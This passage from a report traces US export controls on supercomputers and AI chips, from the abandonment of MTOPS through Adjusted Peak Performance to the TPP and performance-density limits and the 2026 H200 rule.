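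Supporters of using the TOP500 list to set the limit liked that anyone could check its benchmark and that one or two new chips would not suddenly change the limit. One weakness is that a computer's rank shows how rare it is, not how dangerous. The people who compiled the list also relied partly on manufacturers and computer experts to answer a questionnaire.

The proposal to measure memory bandwidth targeted the traditional supercomputers that clusters could not replace, so it might have worked better than the other seven proposals. But two of the three manufacturers GAO named were Japanese, so the United States would have needed Japan's cooperation, as it had in 1984.

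The remaining four ideas concerned something other than the rating of a computer:

- **Interconnects.** The government could restrict the switches and interface cards that link computers. This was the most direct answer to clustering, but manufacturers in many countries already made such equipment, and it was fairly cheap. Only some of the most advanced products seemed controllable, because they were proprietary and buyers still needed the manufacturer's support.
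- **Software.** The Defense Department was considering ways to make military programs run on only one type of machine, or destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Most officials and companies thought that the software worth controlling was already secret or commercially protected, and that nobody could control the rest. The head of the Pentagon's computing program pointed to a partial exception, since some commercial programs stopped working unless the vendor supplied a new key each year.
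- **Tagging and remote monitoring.** A device attached to the computer would report back to the United States. This needed the owner's cooperation, and an owner left alone with the device could tamper with it. It also could not reveal which application the computer was running, and legitimate customers worried about privacy might buy from someone else.
- **Military countermeasures.** The armed forces could accept that computers would spread and prepare for the consequences. To do so, they would have to know what other countries could gain from the machines, and the Pentagon had still not assessed this. Congress had asked for a report on countermeasures, but it covered only licensed exports and so left out the parts of most clusters.

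GAO recommended that the Commerce Department appoint a panel of experts to compare the costs and benefits of these ideas. Commerce and Defense replied that the government was already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to show it. GAO later closed at least one of its proposals, noting that nobody had acted on it. In January 2001, outgoing Secretary of Defense William Cohen told members of Congress that his department had searched intensively for a year and found no feasible alternative to MTOPS for controlling hardware, according to a letter that CCRE quotes.

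### Three recommendations to drop MTOPS

Within five months, GAO and two other bodies recommended that the government stop using MTOPS. They disagreed about what should come next.

The second report, dated February 2, 2001, came from the Defense Department. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to the Defense Science Board, while Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) describes it as a Pentagon report released by Delores Etter, the deputy undersecretary for science and technology. It concluded that buyers had easily been able to get around MTOPS controls since late 1999, and that limits meant for supercomputers now applied to small and midrange servers. It recommended dropping MTOPS controls on high-performance computers and protecting specialized military software instead.

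The third came that spring from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that CSIS rejected any single measure of performance, including MTOPS, because high-performance computers were no longer mainly stand-alone machines. It wanted to end the export controls on these computers altogether. Like the Pentagon, it recommended protecting military software. CSIS's president, John Hamre, said in Washington Technology's *Study* (2002), "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code."

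Hamre had firmly opposed these exports as deputy secretary of defense. Bennett told the Senate hearing that Hamre had changed his mind because foreign manufacturers might win the markets that American ones could not enter, and the Pentagon might then have to buy from them. Phillips considered this concern legitimate but said that American companies still had most of the market.

The design of the F-22 fighter gives some support to the emphasis on software and skill. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a widely cited report that engineers designed it on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the rating of Apple's Power Mac G4. But stronger software protection would only keep American programs from foreign engineers, not prevent them from writing their own. The State Department said in 2002 that some of the countries under control might be among the best at writing software for clusters. Susan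 Westin, presenting the auditors' findings in March 2001, testified that nobody had yet identified or developed the new software controls.

GAO was more cautious than the Pentagon and CSIS. Thompson asked Westin whether the faults of MTOPS meant there should be no measure or no control, and Westin said this was definitely not the auditors' conclusion. They wanted someone to study the alternatives first.

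Some people defended MTOPS itself. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, they argued that it put every type of computer on one scale that companies and officials already understood, and that the government could raise the limits as technology improved. They also thought an imperfect measure was better than none, since there was no clear replacement.

Westin's testimony offers some evidence for this view. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent the government more than 3,700 notices of planned sales to tier 3. Officials required license applications for 204 and did not approve 165, in some cases because of concerns about the buyer. They approved the other 39 with conditions. Officials do not need a very accurate measure to choose which sales to review more closely. Commerce and Defense officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because they had stopped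 so few of the sales. The auditors could not settle the question, since nobody had assessed what the 165 computers would have meant for American security. The notices also could not reveal much about clusters, because reviewers never saw sales of computers below the notice level.

The law also kept MTOPS in use. Congress had written the unit into the notice requirement in 1997, so the administration could raise the threshold but could not replace the unit without new legislation. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on computers and advised the next administration to seek repeal of the requirement. That December, the European Union proposed that Wassenaar Arrangement members drop their MTOPS limit for computers. The United States refused, partly because US law still required the use of MTOPS, according to the Commerce Department's reply to GAO.

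## From MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance, 2002–2022

By the spring of 2001 GAO, the Pentagon and CSIS had all recommended dropping MTOPS, but the 1997 law kept the controls on computers in place. In May 2003 the House voted on an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have repealed the law's provisions on notices, visits and reports to Congress. The amendment failed by 207 votes to 217, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

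By then little trade depended on the result. American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, about 3 percent of their worldwide exports of such goods. License applications for computer equipment, technology and software bound for China totaled $35 million in fiscal 2004. With the limit at 190,000 MTOPS, repealing the law would have freed very few sales, so keeping it cost exporters little.

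### The processor rule of January 2003

Four months before the vote, the Bush administration had lifted most of the limits on general-purpose microprocessors, the main chips in PCs and servers, to match a change the Wassenaar Arrangement made to its common list in February 2002. Under the new rule, the limit of 6,500 MTOPS for a single chip applied only to sales to countries that the United States designated as supporters of terrorism. The rule also introduced a license requirement for processors going to military buyers, or for military use, in countries such as China and Russia.

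For chips, the government went back to separating military from civilian buyers, a distinction it had dropped for complete computers in October 2000. The two sets of rules were inconsistent. A civilian company in China could import any number of fast processors without a license, but it needed one for a finished computer above 190,000 MTOPS. A new desktop PC in 2004 was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 to 32 of them together nominally matched the limit.

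### How Adjusted Peak Performance works

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments compared the government's computing needs with benchmark results. They concluded that some expensive, specially ordered machines were still controllable, but that MTOPS identified them poorly. According to the Federal Register, MTOPS overstated the value of PC chips for scientific work by as much as a factor of two because it gave credit for operations on short numbers. It also arguably understated traditional vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

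A committee of industry and government representatives that advised the Commerce Department devised a replacement for MTOPS, called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented it on April 24, 2006.

McLoughlin and Fergusson thought in January 2006 that the new measure might need approval from Congress, since the 1997 law named MTOPS. The administration instead sent Congress the report the law required for a higher limit, and stated the limit in the new unit. Congress never rewrote the provision, and the text Counsel Stack reprints still refers to millions of theoretical operations per second.

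The calculation is much shorter than the one for MTOPS:

1. Count the floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can perform in one clock cycle, on numbers of 64 bits or more.
2. Multiply by the clock frequency to get the processor's rate, R, in teraflops (trillions of operations per second).
3. Multiply R by a weight, W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.
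4. Add up the results for all the processors in the machine.

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Adjusted Peak Performance is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). To count as a vector processor, a chip must have built-in instructions for working on rows of numbers, at least two circuits that carry them out, and at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. Ordinary PC chips with multimedia instructions did not qualify. The weights came from tests of how much of their theoretical speed vector and non-vector processors achieved on representative programs. Officials described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation.

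The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the APP of several real machines. The Cray XT3 used AMD Opteron processors that ran at 2.6 gigahertz and performed two operations per cycle. Each processor had a rate of 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 gigaflops, or 0.0052 teraflops, and an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. An XT3 with 1,024 processors had an APP of 1.6 WT, about twice the new tier 3 limit of 0.75 WT.

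Each vector processor in a Cray X1E performed 16 operations per cycle at 1.13 gigahertz, for a peak rate of 18 gigaflops and an APP of 0.0163 WT. Its peak rate was about three and a half times an Opteron's, but its APP was more than ten times as high. An exporter could therefore ship an XT3 with up to 480 processors to tier 3 without a license, but an X1E with only 46.

### Faults mended and faults kept

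APP removed the credit for operations on short numbers and ranked vector machines higher, as the government wanted. It was also much easier to calculate. An exporter could usually work it out from a sales brochure, whereas some MTOPS calculations had required secret details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

Adjusted Peak Performance remained a theoretical peak. The guide describes it as a "not to exceed" value that does not account for memory or for moving data in and out of the machine. The weights correct for this on average, but every non-vector computer gets the same 0.3, however much its designers spent on memory and links.

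The treatment of clusters did not change either. A box with four of the Opteron processors has an APP of 0.00624 WT. If an engineer connects 256 such boxes by Ethernet, the cluster has 1,024 processors, as many as the XT3 in the example, but its official APP is still 0.00624 WT, less than 1 percent of the limit. The guide treated InfiniBand and Myrinet, fast networks common in clusters, the same way. Exporters had to add processors together only when a manufacturer's proprietary network joined them.

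This position was at least more consistent than the old one. The government had accepted that it could not control clusters, and its new formula targeted the few machines it thought it could control. The 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters already on the TOP500 list.

The formula also created a new gap in coverage by giving an APP of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is. This mattered little in 2006, because the weapons designers and weather forecasters whom officials had in mind mostly needed 64-bit numbers. AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers, so the government later needed a different measure for them.

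Officials used a crude method to convert some of the smaller limits. They found a chip whose MTOPS rating was close to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. For example, they used the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, to convert the limit of 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 WT. According to Intel, the rules for individual processors continued to use MTOPS until November 5, 2007, when the bureau introduced a measure in gigaflops.

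The bureau predicted that the change would reduce license applications for high-performance computers by six over the next six months, or about 90 percent, which implies that it expected about seven without the change. In fiscal 1995, before the tiers, there were 459 applications.

### The weighted-teraflop limits since 2006

The first limit in the new unit lasted more than five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security doubled it in June 2011 to keep control of leading-edge machines while releasing older ones, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised it again a year later. Wassenaar members agreed on another increase in December 2013, which appears in the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The bureau's *Wassenaar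 Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) and the trade journal WorldECR (2017) give the next two figures. The latest figure in the table comes from the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

| Date | Limit for tier 3 (WT) |
|---|---|
| April 24, 2006 | 0.75 |
| June 24, 2011 | 1.5 |
| In force by 2016, after the increases of 2012 and 2013–14 | 8.0 |
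| September 20, 2016 | 12.5 |
| September 25, 2017 | 16 |
| In force by early 2023 | 29 |
| March 14, 2023 | 70 |

The limit rose by a factor of 93 in just under 17 years, doubling about every 31 months. The civilian limit for tier 3 had doubled every 15.4 months between 1996 and 2002. The slower growth was partly due to the long freeze at the start, since from June 2011 the limit doubled about every 25 months.

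The reason for the 2023 increase was similar to the reason for the one in 2002. Servers with 32 processor chips were approaching the 29 WT threshold, and the next generation of chips would take them past it. Banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted such servers for their databases. Wassenaar members expected the new threshold of 70 WT to allow for a few years' growth, and the bureau expected no change in the number of license applications.

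Chips have kept improving since then. AMD (2026) tells exporters that its EPYC 9965 server processor has an APP of 5.391 WT, about seven times the limit that defined a controlled supercomputer in 2006. Thirteen of these chips in one machine would exceed 70 WT.

Each increase for tier 3 still required a report to Congress and a 60-day wait. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the reporting to the Secretary of Commerce, who sent the report for the increase to 70 WT in January 2023. Congress had repealed much of the surrounding export control statute in 2018, but the bureau was still following the 1997 procedure.

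### What remains of the computer tiers

Two of the four tiers, 1 and 3, were still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations as of December 2025. The government abolished tier 2 in 2001, and in 2006 it deleted the label "tier 4" because other rules already covered those countries. The license exception for computers lets exporters send a machine of any speed to tier 1. It doesn't cover tier 3, so a machine above the control limit needs an individual license to go there. Separate rules for AI chips can also require a license, even for machines below the limit.

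Tier 3 had 49 entries in 1996 and has 50 now. It includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, as the 1997 law requires. It also includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iraq, Libya and Sudan have moved in from the old tier 4, while Andorra and Vanuatu have been in tier 3 throughout.

The bureau has moved some countries between tiers when it had a reason to review them. Bulgaria moved to tier 1 in 2006, and Albania and Croatia in 2011, each after joining NATO and improving its export controls. Montenegro joined NATO in 2017 and North Macedonia in 2020, but both are still in tier 3, where North Macedonia is listed under the name it gave up in 2019. Burma was in tier 1 in 2006, later moved to tier 3, returned to tier 1 in 2017, and is now in tier 3 again.

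Hong Kong is no longer in tier 1. The United States stopped treating it as a separate export destination in 2020, which closed, at least on paper, the route by which the Sun server had reached Changsha in 1997.

The tiers also affect what technology American companies can share with foreign employees in the United States, because the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's country. Without a license, a company can share technology for developing computers of up to 175 WT with employees from most tier 1 countries, and up to 50 WT with employees from tier 3 countries. There is no limit for employees from close allies.

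An exporter who applies for a license to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country must still attach a security plan signed by the user, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. The requirement refers readers to another paragraph for the list of tier 3 countries, but that paragraph lists tier 1. The 2006 rule contained the same mistake, which probably would not have lasted twenty years if many people had needed to follow the reference.

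### Did the controls delay anyone?

The Cold War provides the strongest historical case that export controls delay a rival's technology, but it is weak evidence about a performance limit on finished computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson argue that the effect of CoCom became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and outsiders saw the woeful state of its technology. However, CoCom members also withheld chipmaking equipment and much else, and a planned economy could have fallen behind for many other reasons.

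For the later period, the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by their speed on the Linpack benchmark, gives a rough measure of how far other countries were behind the United States. The table compares the first American and Chinese machines on the list to pass each of three speeds.

| Linpack speed | First American machine | First Chinese machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 teraflop | ASCI Red, June 1997 | DeepComp 1800, November 2002 | 5 years 5 months |
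| 100 teraflops | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 | Dawning 5000A, November 2008 | 3 years 5 months |
| 1,000 teraflops | Roadrunner, June 2008 | Nebulae, June 2010 | 2 years |

In 1998, American officials doubted that China, India or Russia could build a machine much faster than 2,500 MTOPS. In November 2007, India's Eka ranked fourth on the TOP500 list with 118 teraflops, a year before any Chinese machine passed 100 teraflops. Russia's Lomonosov, at Moscow State University, ranked twelfth in November 2009, and China's Tianhe-1A ranked first in November 2010. All three machines used American processors.

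The gap with China narrowed while the United States relaxed its limits. Supporters of controls could argue that the controls had held China back until the government gave them up. It is equally possible that China was getting richer and training more engineers, and would have caught up at about the same rate anyway.

A comparison with Brazil gives some support to the second view. Brazil had faced no American limit on computers since 1999, but when Tianhe-1A reached first place, no Brazilian machine was in the top twenty. Access to American supercomputers was not enough to produce a leading computing program, and China built one without it. The controls may still have delayed China.

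The list has other weaknesses as evidence. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and a weapons laboratory may prefer not to. Linpack also suits clusters unusually well, so a country without vector supercomputers, the machines the controls worked best against, could rank high on the list and still be slow at some military calculations. The ranking also doesn't show what a computer was used for. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate in 2001 that China had recently used supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons, but such a claim doesn't show how much sooner China could have done so with faster ones.

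Sales records suggest that the limits rarely kept buyers from getting the machines they wanted. The American machines that China had bought by September 1997 averaged less than half the speed that the civilian limit allowed. If the limits did delay buyers, the most likely cases are the 165 proposed sales to tier 3 countries that officials did not approve between 1998 and 2000. Measuring the delay would require knowing whether those buyers went to another supplier, built a cluster, waited for the next increase in the limit or gave up, and there seems to be no public record of anyone trying to find out.

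Refusing an export can also create a competitor. In the late 1980s India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer to forecast the weather, but the United States would sell it only a smaller model. India set up a national computing center in 1988, which completed the first Param supercomputer in 1991 using British processors. India may have gone without better forecasts for a few years, but a group of its engineers learned how to build parallel computers.

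### The Intel refusal of 2015

The clearest case of delay concerned Tianhe-2, the supercomputer that had led the TOP500 list since June 2013, and did not involve a performance limit. Designers at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, the military school that had obtained the Sun server in 1997, had built Tianhe-2 from 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel coprocessors, which handle the heaviest arithmetic. They had also designed the network that connected the chips.

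Tianhe-2 had a theoretical peak of about 55,000 teraflops, or roughly 16,500 WT with the 0.3 weight. That was about 2,000 times the 2015 limit of 8.0 WT for a single imported computer. But Intel had sold chips, each far below the limit, and nobody had exported a computer of that size.

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a license to supply further chips for certain Chinese supercomputers, and then refused to grant one. In February 2015 it added the university and the national supercomputer centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Officials believed Tianhe-2 and its predecessor were contributing to work on nuclear explosives. The refusal became public that April. Other civilian customers in China could still buy the same processors.

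The university had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's peak speed in 2015 with newer Intel chips. It designed its own coprocessors instead, and the upgraded machine appeared on the list in June 2018, at 61 petaflops (61,000 teraflops). The US refusal to export the chips probably accounts for most of the three-year delay, although supercomputer projects often run late for other reasons.

A Chinese center outside the four organizations got a faster machine sooner. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflops, using processors designed in China. Its engineers had been developing that family of chips for about a decade, so the refusal cannot have started that work.

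## Performance thresholds for AI chips, 2022–2026

The 2015 refusal applied to only four Chinese organizations. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, which it would normally refuse. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once and were originally designed to draw images in games. Nvidia, an American company, has over 90 percent of the market for GPUs in data centers.

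The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave many reasons that had also been given in the 1990s, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and radar. It added AI systems that speed up military decisions, and AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau could not use Adjusted Peak Performance to control AI chips, because that measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, so the company's leading AI chip of 2025 would rank below its 2022 predecessor on that measure.

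### How to calculate total processing performance

The October 2022 control covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

In 2023 the bureau named the first of these figures total processing performance (TPP) and tidied up the formula, because companies had found several ways to calculate it:

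TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because each of these counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count the same way when they advertise a chip's speed, so an exporter can normally multiply the advertised speed by the bit length to get total processing performance. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter has to ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

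Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 156 trillion on 32-bit numbers, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a critique of the controls. Either figure gives a TPP of 4,992 (624 × 8 or 156 × 32). This was only 4 percent above the processing limit, and the chip's transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials almost certainly chose both limits to catch it. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16).

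TPP and MTOPS are both theoretical peaks that an exporter can calculate without running the chip. Both leave out memory speed, and both give less weight to operations on shorter numbers. TPP reduces that weight more sharply, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one, while the MTOPS formula counts it as half.

A chip can often do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Suppose a chip performs 100 operations on 64-bit numbers in the time it takes to perform 400 on 16-bit numbers. Its MTOPS rating would be twice as high for the short numbers, which overrates the chip, while its TPP would be the same for both.

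### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia reduced the transfer rate, which mattered less to its customers than processing speed. The A800 was an A100 with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 was an H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400 and slower 64-bit arithmetic, but it could do AI calculations as fast as the H100. Its TPP was more than three times the processing limit, yet it could be exported to China without a license under the new control.

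Limiting the transfer rate was reasonable, because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle, as they did in the clusters of the 1990s. But the old CTP formula reduced a machine's rating gradually as its links got slower, while the 2022 rule exempted any chip with a transfer rate of 599, no matter how fast it could calculate.

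Engineers could also work around slow links. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and arranged the calculations to make up for the lower transfer rate. The bureau concluded within a year that chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had controlled.

### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced in October and in force from November 17, controlled the A800 and H800 chips. It dropped the transfer-rate criterion, as the National Law Review noted, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a data-center chip under control.

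A buyer might then get the same computing power from more, smaller chips, so the bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of 4,992/826 = 6.0. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19.4.

The table shows how the two measures work together for data-center chips going to China.

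| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau before export |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau before export |

Chips below these limits need neither a license nor a notice under this control. The limits date from 2023, though Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute them to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

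If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but would still need a license because its density would remain 19.4. If the manufacturer split the design into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, and no limit would apply. A customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which is expensive and slow, and the bureau presumably considered that a sufficient deterrent.

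A limit on performance density discourages one kind of workaround but allows another, in which a manufacturer lowers a chip's density by making it larger than it needs to be or by switching off part of it. This wastes silicon but costs less than losing the Chinese market.

The notice procedure resembles the one Congress created in 1997, except that the agencies have 25 days to object instead of 10. The exporter must have a written purchase order, and sales to military buyers do not qualify.

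In the 1990s the law made the government wait up to six months before it could loosen a limit. When the bureau tightened limits on AI chips, it gave about 30 days' notice. Some companies wanted more notice, but the bureau replied that six months' warning of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. According to Gupta and colleagues, Chinese companies stocked up on chips anyway whenever they expected new restrictions.

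### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the same silicon as the H100, with most of its computing power disabled. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is 2.9. The lowest TPP that required a notice at that density was 2,400, so the H20 was exempt because its TPP was a little over 1 percent below the threshold.

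The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's performance as measured by TPP. Gupta and colleagues put it at three-quarters, which cannot refer to peak calculating speed. That figure makes more sense for work that depends on memory, since the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual H100, and can read it somewhat faster. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must fetch a large part of the model from memory for every word or so. A chip with fast memory can do this well even if it calculates slowly, but TPP does not include memory speed.

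The H20 could also train models. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that compared well with the leading freely available models of the time, and stated that it had used H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the published training code and described several methods that made this practical:

- The model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text.
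- Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast.
- The software divides the model among many chips, and the chips exchange data directly without going through the main processor.

The Tencent case shows that a TPP limit could not stop a Chinese company from training a competitive model in 2024. Gupta and colleagues concluded more broadly that better software can defeat any control based on hardware thresholds, but the case does not prove this. American companies can use the same methods on faster chips, so better software does not necessarily reduce their lead. Tencent's code also did not show how many H20s the company needed, how long the training took or what it cost. By TPP, about seven H20s equal one H100, and a company that has to buy, power and connect seven times as many chips is at a disadvantage even if it trains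 a good model.

In December 2024 the government separately restricted exports of the fastest memory chips, but not of memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. As with Intel in 2014, officials wrote to the company instead of changing the published limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

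In four months, the H20 went from exempt to blocked to permitted for a fee, while the published limits on total processing performance and performance density stayed the same. An exporter in 1999 could usually tell from a computer's rating and its buyer whether a sale needed a license, but an H20 exporter could no longer rely on the chip's rating.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to China if it paid the government a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but has more and faster memory.

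The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. A chip now gets case-by-case review, instead of a near-certain refusal, if its TPP is below 21,000 and it can exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory. The exporter still needs a license and must meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
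- Sales to China and Macau do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The total TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau is at most half the total for the same product shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer is not military, screens its own customers and names any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

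The bureau named two chips that would qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 20,900. The limit of 21,000 is roughly 0.4 percent above that, about the same margin as for the civilian limit of July 1999. As in 1999, officials apparently chose the products first and then set the limit to fit them.

The new memory limit means that a manufacturer can no longer make up for a low TPP with very fast memory, at least in this range. The cap on quantity also differs from the 1990s limits, which applied to each machine separately and allowed a buyer any number of machines below the threshold. But the cap is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Their total TPP would equal that of about 140,000 B300s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025.

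Measured by TPP, the new policy returned China to its position before October 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The ratio to the H800 is also 3.54. This comparison understates the change, because the H200 has more memory than the H800 and lacks the H800's deliberately reduced transfer rate.

The new policy did not guarantee sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The bureau expected only about 100 more license applications a year.

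### Growth since 2020

If the 4,800 TPP limit had followed the pattern of the MTOPS limits, ordinary products would have overtaken it within a few years. The table compares the limit with the leading Nvidia chips of each generation. The TPP figures are based on Nvidia's published speeds, except the B300's, which is based on the slightly rounded speed in Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| Chip | Type | Year | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
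|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Gaming | 2020 | 2,270 | 0.5 |
| A100 | Data center | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 2022 | 5,285 | 1.1 |
| H100 | Data center | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| B200 | Data center | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 2025 | 6,700 | 1.4 |
| B300 | Data center | 2025 | 56,000 | 11.7 |

The best data-center chip already exceeded the limit when the bureau introduced that limit, and three years later the best chip's TPP was almost twelve times the limit. Part of the last increase comes from how TPP is calculated. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits, and the rules use the higher figure. For customers who need 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, although its TPP under the rules is 3.5 times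 as high.

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring growth at a fixed bit length. They fitted an exponential trend to the peak speeds of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, all chips | 62 percent | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit speed, best chip each year | 69 percent | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed, all chips | 51 percent | 1.67 years |
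| Memory size, all chips | 23 percent | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth, all chips | 23 percent | 3.4 years |
| Release price, all chips | 15 percent | 5.0 years |

These rates depend on which chips and circuits are counted. The research group Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew only 36 percent a year across 170 devices from several makers, doubling about every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's wider range of chips and its separate treatment of the circuits that Nvidia added for AI in 2017. The Del Sozzo figures are the better guide here because the controls are aimed at the kind of chip they cover. But those circuits gave a large boost that may not happen again, so the trend may slightly overstate future growth.

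AI chip performance has doubled about every 17 months (1.43 years). That is nearly as fast as the government had to raise the civilian limit for tier 3 between 1996 and 2002, when the limit doubled every 15.4 months on average. The government raised that limit from 7,000 to 20,000 MTOPS in the 50 months after January 1996, but left the 4,800 limit for AI chips unchanged in the 50 months after October 2022. If the 4,800 limit had risen with chip performance, by 62 percent a year, it would have reached about 36,000 by December 2026.

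### Gaming cards

The RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card for gamers, was the first Nvidia consumer card with a TPP above 4,800. It went on sale on October 12, 2022, five days after the bureau issued the limit and nine days before it took effect. At first the rule did not restrict the card's export, because its connection to other chips was only about a tenth as fast as the transfer-rate limit.

The 2023 rule removed that protection. The bureau exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so that the new limits would not cover most gaming cards. Without this exemption, a $599 RTX 4070 would have needed a license for China, because its small chip has a density of more than 6. A consumer card at or above 4,800 can be exported to China if the exporter notifies the bureau and no agency objects. Nvidia made slower versions of the RTX 4090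 and its successor for China, both with a TPP just below 4,800.

The exemption relies on a distinction that customers can ignore. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese buyers use RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI. Nvidia's software prevents these cards from communicating directly, which makes them less useful in large groups. In 2024, a small American company, Tiny Corp., published a modified version that allows direct communication on the 4090. Linking many cards is still slower than using data-center chips.

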